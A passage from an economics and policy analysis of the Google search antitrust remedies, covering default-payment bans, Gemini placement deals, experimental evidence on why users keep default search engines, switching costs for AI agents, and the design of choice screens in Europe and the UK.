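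Companies that receive Google's payments testified about what losing them might do, and they had every reason to predict the worst. Mozilla said a ban could put its Firefox browser out of business. Cue said Apple would create fewer new products. Samsung and Motorola expected to invest less in the US, and carriers said Google's money helped them subsidise phones. Mehta called the risk of harm "far from small" but did not say that any particular harm would happen. The danger is most believable for Mozilla, which has long said it could not operate as it does without Google's money, and least believable for Apple.

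He also worried that a payment ban would harm users. A study by the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues had modelled Bing becoming the default in every desktop browser, as a rough stand-in for such a ban. In the model, Google's share fell significantly, but users were much worse off on balance, because people who preferred Google and never checked their settings stayed with Bing. The government objects that the study did not measure what users would gain over time from stronger competition in search.

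Generative AI had also changed Mehta's view of the market. Investors avoided search when he heard the first part of the case, but by 2025 they were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into companies whose chatbots could answer many of the same questions. He thought these companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search firm had been for decades, with the possible exception of Microsoft. This gave him "hope" that Google would not outbid them if they built better products.

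Mehta admitted that the payments could "blunt the effectiveness of the remedies imposed". Google's partners would still have reason to stay with it, because it could pay more than its competitors. He gave this as another reason for ordering Google to share data, since competitors that could not match its payments would have to offer something better or different. He also said he was prepared to reconsider a ban, or a milder measure, if competition did not substantially recover.

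One milder measure would let Google pay for the searches that a partner sends it, but not for being the default. In the example, suppose the incumbent pays the phone maker $6 a user. As the default it has 900 users, so it pays $5,400. If those payments stop when the rival becomes the default, the rival has to pay more than $10.80 for each of its 500 users to beat that total, which leaves it less than $1.20 of the $12 it earns on each. If the payments continue for the 500 people who still use the incumbent, the phone maker keeps receiving $3,000, and the rival needs to pay only a little over $4.80 a user.

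This would make choosing a rival much cheaper without cutting off the partners' income. But the government had not proposed it, and Mehta said he had heard too little testimony about the incentives it would create.

### The government's cross-appeal

The federal government and the states have asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the refusal. The U.S. Department of Justice relies mainly on *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.*, a 1961 Supreme Court case. Du Pont, a chemical company, had unlawfully acquired a large block of shares in General Motors. The trial court declined to make du Pont sell the shares because a sale would have hurt innocent shareholders. It ordered a milder remedy that passed on the voting rights instead. The Supreme Court threw out that remedy and required the sale.

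Under *Du Pont*, a court must first make sure that its remedy ends the violation and restores competition. It may weigh hardship to private parties only when choosing between effective remedies, and it must resolve doubts in the government's favour.

The government says that Mehta skipped the first step, which was to decide whether his judgment would restore competition without a payment ban, and that he only hoped Google would not outbid the AI companies. He also let Google keep the extra revenue that its conduct had brought in, which can pay for the next round of defaults. The states say Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct," as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

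The government's best argument for a ban is the payments' effect on Apple. In 2024 Mehta found that Google's payments not only secured the default but also discouraged Apple from launching its own search engine. Cue told the court in 2025 that he couldn't disagree. If Apple launched a search engine, it would risk losing the payments before it had earned anything from its own searches. Annual contracts and separate choices for each device don't change this incentive, since Apple can still collect the money every year by staying out of search.

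The government replies to the objection about harm to partners that sharing in a monopolist's profits is not a benefit of competition. It also argues that a court may not give up competition in search to help phones and browsers, which are separate markets. It cites a 1972 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ten-year ban on Ford making spark plugs, even though the ban removed a possible competitor. The government adds that if harm to companies that depend on a monopolist could block a remedy, the most entrenched monopolists would often face the mildest remedies.

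If the court accepted Google's general defence that paying more than a rival is lawful competition, the cross-appeal would fail, because a judge would have no good reason to forbid such payments. Google also told Mehta that it had already removed the exclusive terms from its contracts and that competition in AI made further restrictions unfair. Its economist, Kevin Murphy, described the ban as a Hobson's choice for Google's partners. Apple, Mozilla, Samsung and Motorola, whose executives supplied much of the evidence about harm, have filed their own briefs in the appeal, as have Google's competitors Microsoft, OpenAI and DuckDuckGo.

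The best answer to *du Pont* comes from Mehta's opinion. The first question under *du Pont* is whether a remedy would work, and Mehta points out that a ban might not, because Google might keep its defaults without paying for them. The government responds that a ban would immediately send partners looking for income elsewhere. Either could be right, depending on the partner. Apple said it would stay with Google, but a phone maker with thinner profits might well take a rival's money.

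Mehta can also point to the D.C. Circuit's Microsoft decision, which held that an unlawful act does not by itself justify every measure that might increase competition. But his two opinions are hard to reconcile. In September he gave private interests heavy weight against the payment ban. In December he rejected Google's complaint that the one-year limit interfered with its partners' business, quoting *du Pont* for the rule that courts must order effective relief whatever the effect on private interests.

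The government wants the appeals judges to cancel Mehta's refusal to ban the payments and send the question back to him under the *du Pont* test, rather than impose a ban themselves. He could still refuse a ban if he found his judgment effective without one. The appeal was still awaiting argument in October, when the government's final brief warned that AI products might lose their chance to challenge Google if Google could keep buying defaults in the meantime.

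### Google's payments to Samsung and Motorola for Gemini

Google was paying for the default position of its AI assistant before Mehta announced any remedy. Its Gemini Commercial Agreement with Samsung took effect on 1 January 2025, applies worldwide and was due to run for three years, with an automatic extension to the end of 2028. Google pays only for phones and tablets on which Samsung has installed the Gemini app and set both a long press of the side button and the spoken trigger to open Gemini by default.

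According to the September opinion, Samsung receives fixed monthly payments that depend on usage, a bounty for each device that a customer activates, and a share of what Google earns on those devices from Gemini advertisements and subscriptions. The court redacted the amounts. Gemini carried no advertising when Google's executives testified in 2025, so Google was paying for the position well before the product earned much from ordinary users. A rival without another profitable business would have found it difficult to do the same.

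As in search, Google pays the phone maker to be the default. The main difference is that this agreement was not exclusive. Samsung may work with other AI companies and offer them a second button, another spoken trigger or a place on the home screen. Either side can end the agreement once a year.

Even so, the original terms appear to conflict with the later judgment for phones sold in the US. The three-year term exceeds the judgment's one-year limit. The terms also required the app, the button and the spoken trigger together, and Google may no longer make payment for one placement depend on another. Google can still pay Samsung for each separately under annual contracts, and the judgment doesn't restrict what Google does in other countries.

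Google's deals with Motorola show why a payment ban would be hard to write. In June 2024 Google agreed to pay Motorola to market Google services, including Gemini, on Razr and Edge phones. Motorola could not spend the money promoting other companies' AI assistants. Under a separate agreement, Motorola had to preinstall Gemini on the home screen of four models and received a bounty for Gemini subscriptions. Another agreement in 2025 provided a fund for Gemini marketing.

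A Motorola executive testified that the 2024 marketing money brought the company closer to the revenue share it had wanted. A ban that covered only revenue shares would therefore leave Google another way to pay. The 2025 judgment may have a similar gap. It stops Google from paying phone makers to keep rival AI products off their devices, but that rule doesn't mention marketing, so Google may still be able to give Motorola money that can be spent only on promoting Gemini.

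### Apple's agreement to run Siri on Gemini

With Siri, Apple pays Google, the reverse of their search deal. On 12 January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would base its next generation of AI models, including those behind the new Siri, on Gemini. They did not publish the price, but Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year, a small fraction of what Google pays Apple for search.

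Google pays for the Safari default because it brings in users, their queries and advertising revenue. Under the Siri agreement, Apple buys a component from Google and keeps control of the default agent. People still speak to Siri, and Apple decides how it behaves and which services it uses first. The companies said that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and private cloud, so Google shouldn't collect Siri requests as it collects searches from Safari.

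The kind of payment ban the government wants would not affect Apple's licensing of a model from Google, because it would forbid Google to pay for placement, and here Apple pays Google. The agreement may still affect competition, since a company that can license a strong model has less reason to build one. But Apple would lose no income by building its own model or switching suppliers, and it would save the fee it pays Google. Launching a search engine, by contrast, would put at risk billions of dollars in payments from Google.

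Under the 2025 judgment, Google may pay Apple to make Gemini the default in Siri for up to a year, but it can't require Apple to preset Gemini or Google Search anywhere else in return. The one-year limit also covers agreements that require the "use" or "license" of a Google AI product, but the judgment doesn't make clear whether a model that Apple buys to run behind Siri counts as one. If it does, a contract that obliged Apple to use Gemini for several years could break the limit, even though Apple would be paying Google.

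## Why users keep the default they are given

Companies pay to be the default because they expect many people to keep whatever their phone or browser came with. In the phone maker example, 400 of every 1,000 users did so. Why they stay matters for policy, because a remedy that removes one obstacle to switching may leave another in place.

Some people keep the default because it suits them best, and no remedy needs to change that. Others would be better off with a different product but may stay for three reasons. The first is the switching cost, meaning the time and effort of finding the right setting and changing it. Hovenkamp (2023), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, models search defaults as a cost of this kind that nudges people towards the preset engine. The second is inattention, since someone who never considers the question will stay however easy the setting is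 to change. The third is a wrong belief about the alternative. A person may compare the options and stay because they think the rival is worse, when a week or two of using it would have changed their mind.

A simpler settings menu makes switching easier. A choice screen, which makes users pick from a list, also overcomes inattention. Neither shows users what a rival agent is like to use.

### When a user switches

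Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, measured how much each cause contributes to Google's lead over Bing. Judge Mehta drew on an earlier version of the study when he refused to ban Google's payments. In the economists' model, each person uses either Google or Bing, and the browser determines which one they start with: Google in Chrome, Bing in Microsoft's Edge. A person switches only if they are paying attention and the gain they expect exceeds the cost of switching. For someone who is paying attention, the condition is:

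*q + t > c × (1 − d)*

Here *q* is how much better the person believes the other engine is (negative if they think it is worse), and *t* is their personal taste for it. The one-off cost of switching is *c*, and *d* is the weight, just under 1, that they give the next two weeks relative to the present two. If *c* is $2 and *d* is 0.99, the right-hand side is 2 cents, so an expected gain of 3 cents every two weeks is enough to make switching worthwhile. A one-off nuisance will therefore rarely stop someone who expects to use a search engine for years, provided they think about switching at all.

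Some people in the model never pay attention to their choice of search engine, so they keep the default permanently. The rest eventually do. The share of users who leave the default is therefore the share who ever pay attention multiplied by the share who expect a large enough gain from switching. If 70% pay attention and 20% of people would prefer the other engine, 14% leave. The economists assume that people judge their current engine correctly, may misjudge the other one, and know its real quality after using it for two weeks.

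### The experiment with Google and Bing users

The economists recruited people in March and April 2024 through Prolific, an online survey panel. 2,354 US desktop users installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used, from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The results cover the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension to the end. About 96% of them mainly used Google. A small control group learned how to change their bookmarks instead, and their search habits stayed the same.

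In the first treatment, active choice, the researchers asked people which search engine they wanted as their default, told them the decision was theirs, and guided them through the settings. Only 1.2% of Google users moved to Bing. Inattention or a fiddly menu could not have kept the others on Google, so they must have believed it was better. Among Bing users, 14% moved to Google, which suggests that some of them had been using a search engine they liked less. The 14% figure is rough because the final sample had only 65 Bing users.

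The second treatment gave people experience of the rival. The researchers offered Google users money to do at least 90% of their searches on Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose a default again without payment. At $10, 58% switched, and 33% of those then stayed with Bing. Across all the sums offered, including people who turned the money down, Bing had 22% of the group's searches in the last week of the study, compared with 2.5% in the active-choice group. Both groups had made a free choice with help, so the two weeks of using Bing probably explain the difference.

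People who took the $10 also rated Bing more highly after trying it, which closed about a third of the gap they had seen between it and Google. In an exit survey, 66% of those who had stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. The second answer doesn't show that their earlier beliefs were wrong, since a person can get used to a product that is no better than they first thought. The economists reran their model with habit in place of learning and got nearly the same market shares, but learning implies that Google's users had been making a mistake, while habit does not.

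Raising the payment made a large difference at low amounts but little at high ones. Bing got 31% of the group's searches during the two weeks with a $1 payment, 64% with $10 and 74% with $25. Many people barely care which search engine they use, while a minority care a great deal.

In the third treatment, the researchers paid people $10 to make Bing their default for two days and then left them alone. Of the Google users in this group, 81% accepted. Of those, 60% were still using Bing after two weeks and 46% after two months. Across the whole group, including the 19% who declined, Bing's share levelled off at about 40%, compared with 22% among people whom the researchers had asked to choose again. The additional Bing users would apparently have gone back to Google if prompted. When the researchers asked some of those who had stayed why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it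 was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep Bing.

The economists estimate from these differences that 34% of users are persistently inattentive, with a plausible range of 20% to 41%. The study followed people for only two months, which is a short time to establish persistence, though Bing's share had stopped falling by the fourth week. The estimated switching cost is less than half a cent per two weeks. Before trying Bing, the median Chrome user would have wanted $3.20 to use it for two weeks, and $2.99 afterwards. That 21-cent drop changed many people's choices because so many were close to indifferent.

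For some of the people it paid, the team also made Bing worse by having the extension reverse the order of results on each page. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 percentage points, and people rated Bing lower. Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 points, which could be due to chance, though the data would also fit a fall of up to nine points. Google users who had not yet tried Bing had expected its results to be nearly as poor as the reversed ones.

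### What the model predicts for three remedies

The economists then used their estimates to simulate remedies in the US desktop market, treating it as a contest between Google and Bing alone.

| Scenario | Google's share | Change in consumer benefit, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Present situation | 88.9% | none |
| Choice screen when Chrome is first installed | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
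| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| No switching costs, inattention or wrong beliefs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |

A choice screen adds just 1.3 points to Bing's share, because people have to choose before they have tried the alternative. Other researchers also measured a small effect when Google introduced a choice screen on Android phones in Europe.

Barring Google from being the default lowers its share by 39 percentage points. It also does a lot of harm, because many users who never think about the matter end up with a search engine they don't want. Of every 100 Chrome users, about 34 stay with Bing without thinking about it, though most of them would rather have Google. About 18% of the other 66, or 12 people, prefer Bing once they have used it, which brings Bing's total to 46. The loss averages $73 a year across all users, including the many who hardly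 care, and its size depends on how much weight the calculation gives to the people who care most. The economists capped the value of each person's preference at $25 per two weeks. When they raised the cap to $50, the loss grew to almost $110 a year.

The simulation forecasts what happens to users when the default changes. It gives little evidence on whether a ban on Google's payments would change the default, since Apple has said it would keep Google anyway.

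A default followed by a delayed choice screen does better, because everyone tries Bing and inattentive people then get a prompt to leave. Google loses 15 points of market share, with no loss to consumers. In an article for ProMarket, a competition-policy website, the economists recommended a similar remedy that would forbid monopolists to buy default status on major browsers and phones and require a choice screen after a learning period. They concede in the paper that it would be hard to carry out. A regulator would have to decide which rival gets the trial period, and the calculation assumes that each browser resets to Bing only once every six years, when the owner replaces the computer. A remedy that interrupted people more often would be worse for them.

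The paper's findings on data sharing are less encouraging. Mehta relied on this remedy partly because he had left the payments legal. Using Bing's own search records, the economists estimate that access to Google's data on queries and clicks would raise the rate at which people click Bing's top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. In the simulation, Google's share doesn't change after rounding. The economists call this part more speculative than the rest, and it concerns Bing, which already has a great deal of data. They estimate that each doubling of data brings roughly the same improvement whatever the starting point, so a newcomer with a hundredth of Bing's data would gain much more from Google's than Bing would.

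The experiment has other limits. It covered only desktop computers, because parts of it could not run on phones, where changing a default may be harder. The participants came from a paid survey panel. They were younger and better educated than American adults overall, and may have been more willing to change their habits for $10. Nobody took part on an employer-managed computer. The two-day treatment, which provides most of the evidence on inattention, had 136 people in the final sample. The model includes only two search engines, so it cannot show whether a better-known or very different rival would do better than Bing. It also assumes that Google wouldn't respond. Microsoft supplied the Bing data. Three of the economists had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

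### The iPhone study

Kandula, Cohney and Mayer's *Competition by Design* describes an experiment meant to fill the largest of these gaps. It uses Shortcuts, Apple's tool for automating tasks on an iPhone, to change Safari's default search engine without the owner having to look for the setting. Allcott's team had to ask people to change it by hand.

The study has 15 groups, six on desktop computers and nine on iPhones. Some people must change their search engine and keep the new one for at least a week, some must change it but may switch back immediately, and some only have to say which one they want. Some also receive material about DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy. Three of the iPhone groups choose from a list. The ordinary list has Google, Yahoo, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Ecosia, another puts Google last, and another leaves it out. For one more group, the shortcut sets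 DuckDuckGo as the search engine.

Comparing these groups would help separate the causes. The ordinary list removes inattention, while the list without Google also forces people to try something new. The researchers also ask participants to rate the engines in each phase. They argue that if the gap in perceived quality shrinks after people use a rival, improving rivals' technology through shared data will not do much, because the main obstacle would be that so few people ever try one.

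The team was collecting data by September 2025, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Princeton University's *Search Engine Engagement Study*, the consent form for the phone part, requires participants to be people in the US who mainly use Safari and Google on an iPhone, and to remove the Google app if they have it. Removing the app takes away the easiest way around the default, so the experiment may find a stronger default effect than people would show in normal phone use. Until there are results, the claim that phone users stick to defaults more than desktop users is plausible but untested by an experiment of this kind.

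### How both sides use the evidence in the Google appeal

Economists have filed briefs on both sides of the appeal. The U.S. Department of Justice lists one brief from Allcott and his co-author Matthew Gentzkow, and another signed by a third co-author, Tobias Salz, and eleven other professors.

The *Brief of Law & Economics Scholars as Amici Curiae* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026), from 15 scholars supporting Google, argues that people use Google because they like it. It cites the government's own expert, Michael Whinston, who estimated that replacing the Android defaults with a choice screen would move less than 1% of the US market to rivals. On Windows computers, Google still has about 80% of searches even though Microsoft presets Edge and Bing. On Apple devices, about 35% of searches bypass Safari's default, and most of those go to Google too. In the brief's most telling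 example, Mozilla changed Firefox's default from Google to Bing, and by the twelfth day Bing had kept only 42% of the searches.

Whinston's estimate is close to the 1.2% in the active-choice group. But the scholars treat it as a measure of how much the contracts harmed Google's rivals, and the rest of the experiment gives a reason to doubt that. People's picks on a choice screen reflect what they believe about an engine that most of them have never used, and Google's contracts may be one reason they haven't. If so, a choice that looks free is partly a result of the contracts. After two weeks of using Bing, several times as many people preferred it.

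The Firefox figure is harder to dismiss, because those users were given Bing and most of their searches soon went back to Google. But Bing's 42% is many times its usual share, which Google's supporters also have to explain. In the simulation, Google keeps about three-quarters of the market even with every friction removed. These results suggest that Google would still lead without its contracts, but by less.

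Cooper, Fletcher, Gaynor and colleagues (2026) support the government in *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* and propose Pay for Half, a compromise between a payment ban and the current judgment. Google could pay a phone maker for the default on at most half of the maker's devices. The maker would want income from the other half too, so it would look for a rival willing to pay. The maker would have to assign the defaults at random, because otherwise Google could take the half whose owners bring in the most advertising money. Google also couldn't pay more than 40% of its search revenue from the devices it won. Without that limit, it could double the share it pays from 36% to 72% on half the phones and expect the maker to preset Google on the rest for free. The plan would exempt independent browsers such as Firefox, which depend most on the payments.

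Pay for Half would give many people experience of a rival, which a choice screen can't do. Its weakness is that people in the experiment's inattentive third who buy a phone with a rival as the default may never switch back to Google, even if they strongly prefer it. Adding a choice screen after a few weeks would mostly solve this problem. The plan's supporters note on ProMarket that nearly a year into Mehta's remedy, no newcomer had taken a default position from Google. A year is not long in a market this settled, but the result is what one would expect from the arithmetic of bidding.

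### What a personal agent adds to the cost of leaving

A personal agent becomes more useful over time, whereas Bing works about as well on a person's first day as on their hundredth. The agent accumulates four things that a new one lacks. It remembers what the user has told it and is connected to their accounts, such as email, a calendar, an airline and a wallet. It has learned preferences the user never stated, such as avoiding hotels near airports. It also has permissions that the user granted one at a time as they came to trust it.

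A user who switches agents can copy a written list of facts into the new one, and a few companies offer tools for this. Learned preferences are harder to move because they may exist only as patterns across hundreds of old conversations. Accounts and permissions don't transfer, so the user has to connect and approve each one again.

The French Autorité de la concurrence examined the costs of switching in its July opinion. For individuals, it lists learning a new product and losing past conversations and project spaces, which store instructions so that users don't have to repeat them. It thinks these costs are probably lower than those businesses face, which include retraining staff, reconnecting software and waiting for multi-year contracts to expire. But it still considers the loss of memory significant, because agents use memory to tailor their answers, and it expects this loss to discourage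 people from switching for some uses.

An invented example shows how an agent's memory of its user can delay the gain from switching. Suppose a rival agent would be worth $3 a month more to a user than their present one if it knew them equally well. It needs two months to learn about them, and during that time it is worth $4 a month less than the present one. Reconnecting accounts and setting permissions takes an hour, which the user values at $15. Switching therefore costs $23, and the user comes out ahead only in the tenth month. If the memory could move with them, switching would cost $15 and the user would break even after five months.

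The one-off cost of switching search engines matters little because people can spread it over many years. Agents are improving so quickly that a user may expect to reconsider their choice within a year, so a gain that takes ten months to arrive is hardly worth the trouble. We can therefore infer almost nothing about agents from the search estimate of less than half a cent.

Wrong beliefs about a rival agent may also be harder to correct than wrong beliefs about a search engine. Two weeks of using Bing changed many people's minds, but two weeks with an agent that has no information about them could confirm their low opinion of it. The new agent would serve them worse at first, though perhaps not after three months. A delayed choice screen, the most promising remedy in the search simulations, could then send most people back to their previous agent. The choice screen would work better if the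 trial agent started with the old one's memory.

Agents could make users either more or less attentive to alternatives. An agent that carries out standing instructions gives its user few occasions to consider whether another would do the job better, but a monthly bill or a botched hotel booking is a stronger reason to consider it than anything a search engine provides. No one has published an experiment on agents equivalent to the economists' experiment with Google and Bing, so any figure for the share of inattentive agent users would be a guess.

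If switching agents is as hard as it looks, the first default is worth more for an agent than for a search engine. A search company that wins a one-year contract can expect users to follow the new default fairly quickly. But by the time another agent company wins next year's contract, many of the phone's owners will have stored memories in this year's agent and connected their accounts to it, and they will keep using it on a new phone if they can. The one-year limit in the 2025 judgment would then protect competition for new users much better than competition for existing ones.

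### Using several assistants at once

People can escape some of this by using several providers, but few do so in search. In the experiment with Google and Bing, only 6.6% of people made more than a tenth of their searches on an engine other than their default. The Autorité de la concurrence believes that AI users behave differently, with individuals and businesses often using several assistants side by side. It attributes this to free basic versions and to specialised products that do some jobs better. It bases this claim on what companies told it, including one that said consumers can switch easily, and such companies have an interest in the market looking open.

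The authority also warns that using two assistants doesn't mean one can replace the other. Someone may ask ChatGPT about recipes and Claude about spreadsheets, and still find it hard to move either task to the other assistant. The warning applies more strongly to agents. Asking a second chatbot a question takes a few seconds, but a second agent needs its own access to the user's calendar, inbox and payment methods, and two agents using one calendar can book the same evening twice.

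Many people are reluctant to give even one agent that much access. The authority cites a survey by Fevad, the French online retailers' federation, on what holds people back from letting an agent make a purchase. Some 57% wanted to keep full control, 46% worried about the security of payments and 45% about the confidentiality of their data. People with those worries have little reason to give the same details to a second agent. The authority expects the transfer of data between agents to become a central issue if people start to favour a single one.

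### The growth of ChatGPT and Gemini

The best evidence against the power of defaults is ChatGPT, which passed a billion users although OpenAI had no operating system on which to preset it. Hundreds of millions of people sought it out on devices whose makers had preset something else. In the brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, scholars supporting Google conclude broadly that if AI companies are thriving without Google's data, the theory that Google's contracts denied its rivals scale has failed.

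Under the switching rule, people leave a default when they notice an alternative and expect a large gain from it. In late 2022 ChatGPT offered something that no preset product did, and it was widely covered in the news. Its success shows that a plainly better or new product can overcome a default, but not that a slightly better one can. The experiment suggests that defaults matter most when people see little difference between products. The Autorité de la concurrence finds that the underlying models are becoming more alike in performance. If agents also become more alike, fewer users will have a strong reason to look beyond the one on their phone.

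Cooper and colleagues answer that AI companies that want to compete in general search need the same defaults and preinstalled positions as any other search company, and that Google may still pay to preset Gemini. This is a fair point about search, but ChatGPT's growth shows that it is overstated if they mean AI assistants in general.

Google could build Gemini into its own products, and Gemini has grown to more than 900 million monthly users. *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*, from the advocacy group Economic Liberties, argues that this growth proves the court let Google off too lightly. The growth alone can't prove that, because Gemini also improved over the same period, enough for Apple to choose it as the basis for the new Siri.

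Google's early payments to Samsung are better evidence that it values the default position. Google would have had less reason to pay if it had expected people to seek out Gemini anyway.

Comparing Gemini use on Android phones and iPhones would help show how much of its growth came from being preset. Android owners often have Gemini preset, while iPhone owners have to install the app. If people with similar habits used Gemini about equally on both, its quality would probably explain most of its growth. If use were much higher on Android, and stayed higher after people had tried ChatGPT, the default would explain much of the growth.

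Memory makes people slower to leave whichever agent they settled on first, so it could help either a preset agent or a rival. For many people that first agent was ChatGPT, which Apple and Google did not preset, and those users will be harder to win over with a default alone. Many others have never handed a task to any agent, so they have no earlier choice to give up when they use the one already on their phone.

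## Choice screens

In Allcott and colleagues' simulation of US desktop search, a choice screen reduced Google's market share by only about one percentage point. The effects of real choice screens have ranged from almost nothing in most of Europe to a large shift in Russia. The screens' design explains part of the difference, and people's existing opinions of the listed options explain much of the rest.

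### What past screens did

In 2009 Microsoft settled a European Commission case over its bundling of Internet Explorer with Windows by promising to offer users other browsers. From March 2010, Windows users in Europe who had Internet Explorer as their default saw a "ballot" of 12 browsers, with the five most popular in front. The Commission counted 84 million browser downloads through the ballot by November. Some of those people would have downloaded Firefox or Chrome anyway, and Internet Explorer was also losing users in countries without a ballot, so the count overstates what the ballot achieved.

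In 2011 a software bug removed Microsoft's browser ballot from many new computers. The bug lasted 14 months, according to *Consultation* (2026), in which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews earlier choice screens. About 15 million people were not shown the ballot. The European Commission had relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance, and in March 2013 it fined the company €561 million.

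Russia's choice screen, which followed a 2017 settlement between Google and the country's antitrust authority, let Android users choose between Google and local search engines, chiefly Yandex. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025) estimate that Google's share fell by more than ten percentage points in Russia, but by less than one point in the European Economic Area after Android users there got a screen.

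Yandex was already well known in Russia, so many people who saw the screen had used it and liked it. Most European users saw rivals they had never tried. The Russian settlement also barred Google from demanding exclusive preinstallation, which let phone makers preset Yandex themselves, so the whole change can't be attributed to the screen.

Google introduced its first choice screen for Android in Europe in April 2019, after the Commission's 2018 decision. The screen listed five search engines and appeared when someone opened the Play Store, but picking one only downloaded its app. The search box on the home screen and Chrome's address bar still sent queries to Google. In March 2020 Google added a screen to the phone's set-up and made the choice apply to the search box and the address bar. Even so, a large majority of UK users who saw the new screen have picked Google in every month since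 April 2020.

At first, Google made its rivals bid for places on the 2020 screen. In each country it listed itself and the three highest bidders, and a bidder paid only when a user selected it. The economist Michael Ostrovsky showed that this rule favors engines that earn more from each user over engines that more people would choose. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people would choose engine A if it were listed, and A earns $5 from each. Only 2 would choose engine B, which earns $12 from each because it shows more advertisements. For every 100 people, a place on the list is worth $50 to A and $24 to B. But when engines bid per user gained, A can offer at most $5 and B up to $12, so B wins the place and eight fewer people leave Google.

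Charging for each appearance would give the place to A. Charging per user also encourages A to earn more from each person, perhaps by showing more advertisements, even though this would put some people off. DuckDuckGo won a place in every country in the first auction but in only a few by the end of 2020, and it complained that it had lost because it refused to make as much money as possible from its users. In September 2021 Google made the places free and extended the list to as many as 12 providers.

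The DMA brought a new choice screen to the EU in March 2024. Unlike the older screens, it also appears on Google's Pixel phones and in Chrome on iPhones and desktop computers. DuckDuckGo says that in countries where it is about as well known as in the UK, its selection rate rose by about 40% compared with the older Android screen, so a rate of 1% would have become 1.4%. But it also says Google has largely kept its market share since the DMA.

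Slow delivery may explain some of the weak result. DuckDuckGo complained in *Roadblocks to Competition* that Google had not yet shown the updated screen to more than 250 million Android users in the EU.

The DMA also led Apple to show iPhone owners a list of browsers. Mozilla reported that daily use of Firefox on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France in the following months, though from a low base. When Apple had to show the list again eight or nine months later, DuckDuckGo gained about as many installations as it had the first time, so many people who had passed it over once were still open to it. But DuckDuckGo says the iPhone screen also boosted Chrome. A list takes the advantage away from the preset product but may give most of it to the best-known rival, which on an iPhone is Chrome.

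### Seven design decisions

Eligibility rules determine which products can appear on a choice screen. A test that is too strict keeps newcomers out, while one that is too loose may lead someone to pick a product that can't do the job and blame the screen. In January 2026 the CMA proposed admitting only services that a "significant proportion" of UK users regard as general search engines. Mozilla (2026) objected that a search engine with less than 1% of the market may still have tens of thousands of users, and suggested requiring a significant number of users instead. Measures of popularity can also be too strict. Mozilla says that in Japan, a shortlist based on the number of installations can shut legitimate browsers out for long periods.

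The length of the list matters less than one might expect, at least up to about a dozen names. In a Mozilla experiment published in 2023, people preferred a screen with 12 browsers to one with five. A longer list gives small providers a chance, but people focus mostly on the options listed first.

The order of providers on a choice screen matters. The European consumer organisation BEUC found in an experiment it ran that more people chose a competitor when Google appeared further down the list. According to its *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary*, the CMA gave the same kind of evidence as its reason for random order. The screen has to shuffle the whole list, because if it shuffles the five largest providers at the top and the smaller ones below them, no small provider can ever come first. DuckDuckGo wants to go further and keep Google out of the top positions.

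The text on a choice screen has to make up for people's limited knowledge. Some confuse a search engine with a browser, so they may not understand what they are choosing. BEUC found that an explanatory page before the list made people pause and think about which engine suited them. In Mozilla's experiment with browsers, information pages helped but could not close the gaps in people's knowledge. Mozilla warns that people who remain unsure tend to pick the most familiar name.

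The timing of a choice screen can have a larger effect than its wording. Mozilla found that almost twice as many people chose the preinstalled browser when the screen appeared the first time they opened a browser as when it appeared during the phone's set-up. People opening a browser usually want to get to a website, and picking the familiar name is the quickest way past the list, whereas people setting up a phone are already answering questions about it.

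A screen that appears only at set-up reaches people slowly. The CMA found that Google's set-up screen appears in a year on about 20% of the Android devices in use in the UK, or about 40% of those able to show it. In a 2025 survey, 21% of Android users had got their phone three to four years earlier and another 6% more than five years earlier. Repeating the screen would reach these people, but someone who has already chosen DuckDuckGo may take a second screen as a hint that something is wrong with that choice, or may pick Google in the hope that the questions will stop. Mozilla and DuckDuckGo both want Google not to force people who have already left it to choose again.

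Finally, a choice may cover one route to the product or all of them. On Android phones in the UK, the choice applies to the home-screen search box and Chrome. Circle to Search, which lets people look up something on their screen by drawing around it, always uses Google. DuckDuckGo says that if the user deletes the chosen app, the search box goes back to Google without asking. The consumer group Which? (2026) wants the chosen provider to appear consistently across the main routes, so people can see that their choice took effect. In DuckDuckGo's own data, people kept using its app longer when the choice covered several routes at once, and longer still when the phone put the app in the dock, the row of icons at the bottom of the home screen.

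### Why Judge Mehta refused a choice screen

The US government asked Judge Mehta to require choice screens on Google's own products and to have Google encourage its Android partners to show them. He refused in his September 2025 opinion, for two main reasons. Courts are wary of designing products, and requiring a screen in Chrome would mean ordering a design change. He also doubted that a screen would help competition much, because the European ones had changed Google's share so little.

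The European results support him on the second point, but they come from screens that people saw once, often years ago, and that did not let them try the alternatives. The results are therefore a fair guide to the screen the government requested, but a poor one to what a better screen could do. His first reason concerns the role of courts, so it applies less to a regulator. In the UK, the 2024 act that created the strategic market status regime expressly lets the CMA dictate how a designated firm presents options and default settings to its users.

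A US phone maker could still add a choice screen voluntarily, but it has little reason to, because it can't sell the default position if users choose it themselves.

### The UK plan and its revision

The CMA published its first proposal on 28 January 2026. Google would have to show a search choice screen that people could not skip, at set-up and at least once a year afterwards. The requirement would cover Android devices that come with Google Search, including Pixel phones, and Chrome on iPhones and computers. The CMA estimated that including Chrome would add 15 to 35 million devices a year.

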